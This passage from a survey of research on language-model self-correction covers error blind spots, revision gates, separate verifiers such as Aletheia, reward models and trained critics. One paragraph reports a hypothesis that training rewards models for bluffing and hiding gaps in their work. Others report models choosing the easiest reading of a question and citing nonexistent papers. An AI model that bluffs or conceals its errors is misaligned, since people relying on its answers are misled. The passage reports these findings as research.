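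Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than with reasoning mode on. Tsui attributes the blind spot to chat models being trained mostly on polished answers. In several collections of such training data, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", while in two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

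These results do not show that adding "Wait" to every answer is a good idea. Every problem contains an error, so the benchmark measures how often models fix wrong answers but not how often they spoil correct ones. A word that made a model doubt everything would score well. Most of the errors were also planted. Tsui ran a second test with errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it, but moving those errors to the user's message did not help.

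Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, looked more closely at why the location matters. A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, and each carries a label for its source, such as the user, a tool or the system. They planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions of the prompt, the same claim also appeared again, word for word, under a different label. The results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 mathematics problems were:

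| Where the wrong claim appears | Share of claims the model explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Again, as a user's message | 43.3% |
| Again, as a calculator's output | 43.3% |
| Again, in square brackets with no source label | 33.3% |
| Again, in a block of stored "memory" | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, and at least one label made a reliable difference in 10 of them. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only about 7 points, so repetition alone does not explain this. When the prompt warned that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the model rejected just 3.3% of the wrong claims, so general suspicion does not explain it either.

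However, the final answers hardly improved. The models had often recalculated the problem and reached the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. With 30 problems per test, Chen and colleagues could not distinguish changes in final accuracy of up to 17 points from chance, so a modest benefit is still possible. They also chose which claim to relabel, whereas a system in practice would first have to find the wrong claim. Relabelling may therefore be more useful for getting a model to report an error than to fix one. Reporting an error still helps when a person or another program will rely on the intermediate steps.

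Reasoning models also recover from errors without openly correcting them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models, three of which were versions of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K problems, these three reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the reasoning carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%.

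The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Without any planted error, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those. Tsui's results show the same contrast. A planted sum like 3 + 4 = 6 contradicts arithmetic the model reliably gets right, whereas a natural error more often comes from something the model has misread or never learned, and the model will probably miss it on a second pass too. Experiments with planted errors therefore show that a model has some ability to correct itself, but they probably overstate how often it will.

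### Changes of mind during reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". DeepSeek's researchers highlighted these "aha moments" in DeepSeek-R1, and many people took them as a sign that the model had learned to notice its mistakes. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether these moments help, using more than a million reasoning traces from small Qwen and Llama models at many stages of training. The models worked on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and GPT-4o labelled the cases in which a model really changed its approach.

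The models changed their approach in about 6.3% of attempts, and those attempts were usually less successful. In mathematics, the smallest Qwen model was right in 14% of the attempts with a change and 33% of those without. A model probably changes approach more often on problems that are harder for it, so this gap does not show that the changes caused the errors. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap could arise because the model tends to change approach after an attempt has already gone wrong. Still, the result is evidence against treating the word "wait" as a sign of insight.

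In another experiment, the smallest Qwen model was prompted again after it had answered, with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, a recovery rate and a harm rate of about 23% each. When the two rates are equal, a second attempt raises accuracy only if the model starts below 50%, so the same procedure would have hurt a model that started at 60%, if its rates were the same. On crosswords, the second attempt fixed and spoiled almost equal numbers of answers.

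The gains were larger for the 20% of answers about which the model was least certain, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next words. This suggests that a model should revise its first answer only when it is uncertain about it.

### Deciding when to revise

Zhang tested this compromise on 29 open-weight models, using questions from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 tested on Corr2Cause.

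Zhang then trained a "gate" for each combination, a small statistical model that decides whether to revise. The gate sees only the first answer and some facts about how the model produced it, such as the probability the model gave it, its length, and whether it had the requested format. It learns from labelled examples which of these predict a helpful revision and which a harmful one. Because the gate decides before the model writes a revision, each answer that it leaves alone also saves the cost of a second attempt. Four of the results show how differently this can turn out:

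| Model and task | First answer | Every answer revised | Gate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B best support the gate. Revising every answer lowered the model's score by more than 8 points, while revising selectively raised it by 5. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, and the gate added 0.6 points. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate eliminated a gain of 27 points. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it prevented a collapse, but the final score was still slightly below that of the first answers.

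Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly with self-correction, but the result has two problems. Revision fixed 381 of the model's 1,089 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, almost one in five. The starting score of 17.4% is also strangely low. Jiang and colleagues measured 76.9% on GSM8K for the previous version of the same model, and Zhang does not explain the difference. One GSM8K run with another model limited each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. If Llama had a similar limit, the second attempt may mainly have given it room to finish.

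Formatting can distort results in the other direction. When Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, revised its BoolQ answers, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, below the score of about 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The revisions must have reversed many right answers or produced answers that the scoring program could not read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

The wording of the instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. On average, all five lowered accuracy. A neutral request to double-check, and to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. The more forcefully an instruction urged the models to switch, the more harmful changes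 it added, and it added fewer helpful changes than harmful ones. A very cautious instruction can prevent revision altogether. In one GSM8K run, the prompt told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could name a concrete contradiction. The model kept every answer that the scoring program could read, and had 533 problems right both before and after.

A designer could also choose, for each model and task, whether to always keep the first answer, always revise it, or follow the gate. In Zhang's results, the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. The gate was chosen for 24 of the 28 BoolQ combinations but for only 11 of the 28 on GSM8K, where always revising was chosen just as often.

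Zhang acknowledges several limits to these findings. The study excludes the leading commercial models, the benchmarks are not especially hard, and prompts and length limits varied between models. Complete records were available for checking only two of the combinations. For many of the gates, Zhang could not confirm that the training and test questions were separate, and therefore calls the gate results exploratory. A gate also needs labelled examples, and nobody has shown that a gate trained on one task works on another. The counts of combinations that gained or lost from revision are more reliable because they do not depend on the gates.

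### Checking in a separate pass

The strongest evidence that models can correct themselves comes from systems that check answers in a separate prompt, often with a separate long stretch of reasoning. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia. Its generator, verifier and reviser all consist of calls to a Gemini model, and they work in ordinary mathematical prose. The agent keeps checking and revising until the verifier approves a solution. If it reaches a preset number of attempts first, it reports that it found no solution.

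Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they had noticed that a model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing, provided it saw only the finished solution and not the reasoning behind it. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it cannot solve a problem, which would discourage it from exposing its own gaps. Alternatively, a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its conclusion. After pages of argument for a false result, that result is the likely continuation, so a model that rereads those pages will tend to accept it. Without those pages, the model can judge the solution by what it contains.

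Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the solutions. Without search or any other tool, Aletheia scored 93% overall and 96% on the 29 problems for which it returned solutions. Deep Think, Google's system for hard reasoning problems, scored lower with the same base model at every amount of computation they tried. Aletheia's advantage therefore does not come only from using more computation, which was a successful objection to many earlier claims of self-correction. With a newer base model from February 2026, Aletheia scored 95%.

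In 2025, Huang and Yang, who are not the Huang and colleagues of the early tests, built a pipeline similar to Google's agent. According to Feng and colleagues, it raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on that year's Olympiad problems.

Aletheia did much less well on problems that nobody was known to have solved. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open. Here it could also search the web, so this was not a pure test of self-correction. Its verifier narrowed the 700 attempts to 212 that might be correct, and mathematicians then examined those. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 divided as follows:

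| Result | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the solutions that passed Aletheia's own check were therefore wrong. The verifier may still have caught most of the wrong attempts. If all the attempts that Aletheia withheld were also wrong, there were about 625 wrong attempts in total, and the verifier let through 137 of them, or 22%. Because most attempts at open problems are wrong, even a modest rate of false approvals lets through more wrong solutions than right ones. The same verifier would look very reliable on easier problems, where most attempts are right.

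The 50 solutions to unintended readings are perhaps more worrying. Feng and colleagues observed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would immediately see that it wasn't the intended one. A verifier that uses the same model is likely to accept the same reading, so it can check every step of the proof and find nothing wrong. Of the 13 solutions to the intended questions, nine matched results already in the literature. The other four appeared to be new, although two answered only part of the question.

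The Erdős results come from a November 2025 version of Gemini that Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than the January 2026 version. In February 2026 they ran Aletheia twice, with newer models, on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged nine of the 12 solutions correct. This rate is far higher than on the Erdős problems, but the difference does not directly measure progress, because the FirstProof problems were already known to have solutions.

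### What separates the failures from the successes

Checking answers in a separate prompt is not enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues also showed their models finished answers in a new prompt, and the models still picked little better than chance. Those models were weaker than Aletheia's, and the tasks also differed. A proof gives the reasons for its conclusion, so a checker can test each step without having to find the proof. The answer to a trivia question comes with no reasons, so whatever led a model to write a false answer can also lead it to accept that answer later. BoolQ fits this pattern, since it had the highest share of combinations that lost accuracy after revision. But the models also started with high accuracy on BoolQ, which would make losses more likely anyway.

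The systems also differ in what happens when the checker makes a mistake. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested, the revised answer replaced the first one, so a mistaken criticism could turn a right answer into a wrong one. In Aletheia, a mistaken rejection leads to another attempt, which must also pass the verifier before anyone sees it. The usual result is more computation, or a report that the agent found no solution. On a set of PhD-level course exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Researchers who have to check every solution by hand may well prefer this to a system that always answers, but a customer who needs an answer to each question may not. A benchmark that counts every missing answer as wrong gives no credit for withholding an incorrect one.

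No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The comparison between Aletheia and Deep Think comes closest. On the 13 Erdős questions that Aletheia had answered as intended, Deep Think solved eight, using the same base model and about twice the computation per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think could have solved. Besides having a separate verifier, Aletheia also uses different prompts, revises its solutions repeatedly and can stop without giving an answer. An experiment could test how much the separation matters by giving the same verifier the solution alone in one condition and the solution with all the reasoning behind it in another.

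The question Huang and colleagues asked now has at least a partial answer. A model's first answer may be wrong because it made a slip or because it followed one line of argument without reviewing the result. It already has what it needs to correct such errors, and a strong model often does so when it checks its work separately. If the model misread the question or never learned a fact it needs, further checks by the same model will probably repeat the error. Aletheia's designers found, for example, that without web search the model often supported its proofs with papers that do not exist. Training it to use search made invented papers much rarer, although it still sometimes cited a real paper for a result the paper does not contain.

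## How is the component that finds the error designed?

Most of the checkers in the last section were ordinary language models prompted to look for mistakes. A designer can also train a model specifically to find errors. The two most important choices are what the checker returns, from a single number to a page of explanation, and what it learns from. The second choice matters because examples that show where an answer goes wrong are scarce.

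### Scores, step scores and written verdicts

Suppose a model explains its answer about February 1900 in three steps: (1) 1900 is divisible by 4, (2) years divisible by 4 are leap years, (3) so February 1900 had 29 days. The main designs might respond as follows:

| Design | What it might return | What a corrector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer scorer | 0.08 | Try again from the start |
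| Step scorer | 0.97, 0.15, 0.11 | Keep step 1 and rewrite the rest |
| Reasoning verifier | "Step 2 omits the exception for century years, so step 3 does not follow. Reject." | Repair the named fault |

Researchers call a whole-answer scorer an outcome reward model. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, built one from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They collected ten models' answers to thousands of mathematics problems, graded them automatically, and threw out every problem on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Training then pushed the score of each right answer above the scores of the wrong ones. Apart from a term that keeps the scores near zero, it minimised

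$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{\,w_b - c_a}\right)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the scores of the right answers and $w_1, \dots, w_m$ those of the wrong ones. Each term is near zero when the right answer scores far above the wrong one, and grows as the wrong one catches up or overtakes it. The labels are cheap because a program can compare final answers. Each check is cheap too, because the model reads the answer once and writes nothing.

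A score alone gives a corrector almost no information about how to fix an answer, so designers mostly use models that output only a score to choose among several answers. Even for choosing, a score works better when combined with other evidence. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the highest-scoring of 32 answers was right 60.8% of the time, while the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time. A rule that combined the scores with how often each answer appeared was right 69.1% of the time.

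A step scorer, or process reward model, needs a label for every step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used collection took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics, uses a threshold to turn step scores into a verdict. The first step that scores below the threshold is the suspected error, and an answer with any such step counts as wrong. Under this rule, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. A checker that passes 95% of correct steps would pass only 36% of correct 20-step proofs if its mistakes were independent.

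Checking less often saves computation and may not reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on AIME problems, less frequent checks could match the best accuracy of checking at every step. Step scores can also guide a model before it finishes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a verifier chose among candidate actions at each step of a computer task. The success rate on the Terminal-Bench benchmark rose from 49.8% with one candidate to 54.3% with nine.

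The reasoning verifier is a language model that writes out its analysis before giving a verdict, which takes a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues compared their scorer with Heimdall, a reasoning verifier with 32 billion parameters. Writing 32 answers to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on one GPU. The scorer judged them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check each answer twice, more than 2,000 times as long. Heimdall's size and the double checking account for perhaps a factor of 40, and most of the rest comes from writing long explanations one word at a time. When computation was limited, sampling more answers and judging them with the scorer worked better, but with enough computation Heimdall gave better results.

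A step checker that explains its judgments does not necessarily find more errors. Rahman and colleagues trained two checkers, one that only marked each step and one that also explained each mark. They tested both on ProcessBench, where a model must name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. The checker without explanations scored 67.5 and the one with them 65.7, on a scale that balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. But when they used the checkers' verdicts as rewards to train another model, that model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with the explaining checker and 44.1% with the other, although several of these benchmarks are small.

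### What right-or-wrong labels leave out

A program can label the answer 29 as wrong by comparing it with the correct answer, 28, but the label doesn't show that the error is in step 2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmniVerifier-M1* that a critic that learns only from such labels can earn rewards by guessing. They also rewarded their image checker for marking the faulty region, which worked better when they trained judging the image and marking the region as separate tasks.

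Wu and Raghunathan give an example of a correct verdict with a useless critique. The problem is to count the triples of whole numbers $(a, b, c)$ from 1 to 5 for which $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ is not divisible by 4. The right answer is 48, and the generator answered 54. An untrained verifier rejected this answer, but then recalculated the count as 54 in its critique and concluded that "the final answer is actually correct". A corrector would do worse with this critique than with the rejection alone.

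One remedy is to label steps without human annotators. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times and kept the majority judgement on each step. On 788 steps that they also labelled by hand, the majority judgement matched their label 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting removes mistakes that vary from check to check, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

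Showing the checker the right answer worked slightly worse than voting, with a ProcessBench score of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer anchors the checker on the outcome. The checker then tends to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. For instance, if a solution wrongly concludes 29, the checker might object to the true statement that 1900 is divisible by 4.

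Another remedy is to train critics on errors that people inserted deliberately, so the location of each error is known. Reference answers can also help to create the labels, as in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), where the checker itself never sees them. Each training example pairs a solution with a proposed error, and the checker learns whether that error justifies rejecting the solution. If the solution is valid, the proposed error counts as false. If it is invalid, models use the reference answer to propose errors, and an error counts as real only if it is judged substantial in at least three of five checks.

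### Learning from a copy that has the solution

Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification (STV), uses reference solutions to teach a model to critique an attempt as well as judge whether it is correct. A model that cannot find an error on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. STV therefore uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives the problem, the generator's attempt and the reference solution, while the "student" receives only the problem and the attempt, as it will in use.

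During training, the student writes a verdict and a critique of an attempt. At each word, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt, $y^\star$ the reference, $V_\theta$ the student and $V^\star$ the teacher, this part of the objective is

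$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two copies give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The letters OPD stand for on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$, comes from reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, and a constant $\lambda$ sets its weight:

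$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

For example, one problem describes a sequence that begins 1, 2, ..., 2020, in which every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The generator's answer, 1010, relied on the assumption that the sequence settles at the plain average of the starting terms. The correct limit is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the averages longer and so count for more. The untrained verifier accepted 1010. The STV verifier rejected it and identified the false assumption, but did not explain how to find the correct limit.

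Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on two groups of about 150 mathematics problems. The model had solved the "hard" problems in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and the "hardest" in none of 32. After up to 20 rounds of checking and revision, it solved 27.4% of the hard problems with the STV verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, STV roughly doubled the success rate, to 5.5%.

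The obvious alternatives helped much less. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped marginally, and training it to imitate critiques that the teacher had written in advance did not help. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the failure of imitation to training only on the teacher's text, which does not prepare the verifier for cases where its own critique departs from what the teacher would have written. Meta-verification also had little effect, but they had no access to DeepSeek's grader and used GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques instead, so this is a weak test of DeepSeek's method.

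STV seems to help by giving both better verdicts and better critiques. When every verdict came from the answer key, as the first section described, STV's critiques still beat those of the untrained verifier by about 3 points on the hard problems. STV's full advantage on these problems is about 7 points, so better verdicts probably account for much of the rest. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions STV accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

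The trained verifiers still write flawed critiques. In one problem, a watch loses 2½ minutes a day. The generator correctly calculated that the watch had advanced 140 hours, but then treated these as 140 hours of real time. The STV verifier first called the 140-hour figure incorrect, then confirmed it, and only then pointed out the difference between the watch's time and real time, so a corrector would have to ignore the first criticism to benefit from the last.

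The gains were larger in science. These are the shares of problems solved on SciKnowEval, which covers biology, chemistry, physics and materials science:

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

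The comparison with larger models favors STV, since the small model had up to 20 chances to revise and the larger models had one attempt. Wu and Raghunathan also chose problems on which Qwen3-8B in particular does badly, which favors STV too, so the untrained verifier is the better baseline. They also compared revision with drawing an equal number of fresh answers and keeping one that the verifier accepted. Revision did better for the ordinary Qwen3-8B but worse for a version given long reinforcement learning on first attempts alone, apparently because that version had never learned to use feedback.

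### Training the generator with the verifier's feedback

The second stage of the method addresses this weakness. Wu and Raghunathan took the generator that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning and trained it further inside the loop. It answered, received the STV verifier's feedback, revised its answer, and earned a reward if the final answer was right. The verifier did not change during this stage.

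The generator got better at using feedback, as expected. More surprisingly, its accuracy before receiving any feedback also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra training steps without the loop produced no gain.

Further experiments tested where the improvement comes from. The figures below average the two groups of problems:

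| How the generator was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Then: continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Then: in the loop, with the generator checking itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Then: in the loop, with the STV verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

First attempts still gained 6.1 of the 7.5 points when the generator gave its own feedback without a reference solution. For first attempts, practice at revising therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the critiques. This may be because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and revision gives the model more ways to reach a right answer on a problem it almost never solves directly. The trained verifier helps more once the loop is running, adding about 4 points.

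### Rewarding a critic for the correction it leads to

If the purpose of a critique is to improve the next answer, it seems sensible to reward the critic when the next answer is right. This also avoids the need for reference solutions or error locations, since a program can check the final answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics. A fixed model answered each question and revised its answer after reading the critique, and only the critic was trained. They compared three rewards:

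| Reward | When the critic earns it |
|---|---|
| Refinement | 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0 |
| Difference | Correctness of the revised answer minus correctness of the first |
| Correction | 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, otherwise 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it turned fewer right answers wrong but did not fix many more wrong ones. Their effects were similar, as expected, since they differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critic cannot change. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but did not reliably preserve right ones.

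Suppose a critic is unsure whether an answer is right, and its objection is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. Under the refinement reward, the critic should object only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the correction reward, it loses 0.2 for spoiling a right answer and gains 1 for fixing a wrong one, so it should object whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in six. *ReCrit* (2026) instead gives its largest reward for fixing a wrong answer and its largest penalty for spoiling a right one.

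Changing these weights changes how readily a critic objects, but it does not directly teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. The critic's reward also depends only on what the corrector does, so the critic gets no reward for finding a real error that the corrector fails to fix, and no penalty for inventing an error that the corrector ignores. Xi and colleagues found that with all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

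Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict matches the answer key. In the second, it earns the refinement reward plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that the first stage produced. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where CTRL is an earlier method that rewards a critic for the corrector's results:

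| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL improves on having no critic by an average of 9.0 points on these three benchmarks, and by 5.7 points on two others that the critic had not trained on. Its average lead over CTRL on the three benchmarks in the table is 3.9 points, which is a better measure of what the two-stage design adds. With majority voting on MATH, critiquing and revising a given number of answers worked better than sampling three times as many without critiques or revisions.

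Rewarding correct verdicts at some point in training seems to matter more than having a separate first stage. On MATH, the smaller 3B model reached 48.6% with both stages and 47.6% without the first. Keeping both stages but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second gave 47.3%. On AQuA, leaving out the first stage lowered the score by 2.8 points.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, tested the same idea on web pages. Their system, WebLoop, uses one set of weights to write a page, criticise its code and revise it. The critic predicts which requirements the page meets, without seeing the results of any tests. During training, a browser tests each page, and the critic's score for diagnosis is its accuracy on failed requirements plus its accuracy on satisfied ones, minus 1. A critic that condemns everything scores 0, no better than one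 that approves everything. These are the results for revised pages on two benchmarks:

| What the critic was rewarded for | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Better revised pages only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Diagnosis first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The staged version did best on both benchmarks, which supports Critique-RL's order of training. The critic's contribution is less clear. A version that learned to revise pages without critique scored 40.0 on WebRise, only 1.5 points below the staged version and above two of the others. On WebGen-Bench it scored 26.7, far below all four. Training also improved first drafts, as it did in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment. WebLoop's first drafts scored 39.1 on WebRise, compared with 30.2 for the untrained model.

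### What makes a critique useful

A critique can fail by making a false claim, missing an error, or pointing out an error without explaining how to fix it. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each failure matters. A model drafted detailed captions for short videos, and trained reviewers with experience in film or game production critiqued the drafts. The model then rewrote each caption, and the reviewers revised their critique until it led to an accurate caption.

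This produced about 20,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a corrected caption. Cen and colleagues used most of them to train Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that can process video, to write captions, recognise the better of two captions and write critiques. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro introduce one kind of flaw at a time into the critiques and repeated the training. Given the critique "the man is wearing black, not white", Gemini might change "black" to "blue" to make it inaccurate, or keep only the point that he is not wearing white to make it unconstructive. To make a critique incomplete, it would leave out a needed correction.

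| Training data | Caption score | Better caption recognised | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Unconstructive critiques | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete critiques | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate critiques | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Corrected captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |

All three kinds of damage removed most of the benefit. For writing captions, inaccurate critiques were hardly better than no critiques, and the model trained on them recognised the better caption no more often than chance. Quality control by a second reviewer also made a large difference. Without it, the caption score was 14.8.

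It is more certain that the three failures matter than how they rank. The ranking depends on how badly each edit damaged a critique, and one false colour may do more or less harm than one missing correction. The caption and critique scores also measure overlap with the wording of a human reference, so a critique that makes the same point in other words scores lower. Finally, the experiment tested critiques as training data. A model trained on thousands of bad critiques learns to write more of them, but a strong corrector that reads a single one might notice the false claim and ignore it.

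*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts with images. The critic's feedback is rewarded only if it helps a fixed model improve its answer, and is otherwise treated as neutral. This discourages advice that could apply to any answer.

### How strong must a critic be?

A weak critic could help a stronger corrector, because it may notice errors that it can't fix. Wu and Raghunathan tested smaller verifiers with the 8B generator on the hard mathematics problems. After STV training, a verifier half the generator's size led to 26.4% of problems being solved, compared with 27.4% for the full-size one. A 1.7B verifier reached 21.7%, slightly above the untrained 8B verifier's 20.6%. Since the verifier runs in every round, a smaller one saves a good deal of computation.

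*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used weak critics with no special training. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B criticised the answers of Qwen3-8B to 60 AIME problems. The small model solved only 40.0% of the problems on its own, but its critiques raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems. In another experiment, a 3.8B model criticised the 14B model Phi-4. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond.

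To see how much the content of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues produced 16 answers to each question and then gave all 16 the same critique. The "best" critique was one that had led to the repair of a wrong answer, and the "worst" was one that had led to the spoiling of a right answer, where such critiques existed. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 final answers was right:

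| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Each answer's own | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best of the 16, for all answers | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random one of the 16, for all answers | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst of the 16, for all answers | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, results were 9 points better with the best critique than with the worst, and with the worst, revising gave no benefit. On IFEval, even the worst critique led to results 10 points better than no revision, so much of the gain there probably comes from the second attempt itself. The study has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique or with its own critique, so it cannot separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt. The strong model also answers twice in the corrected system but only once in the baseline.

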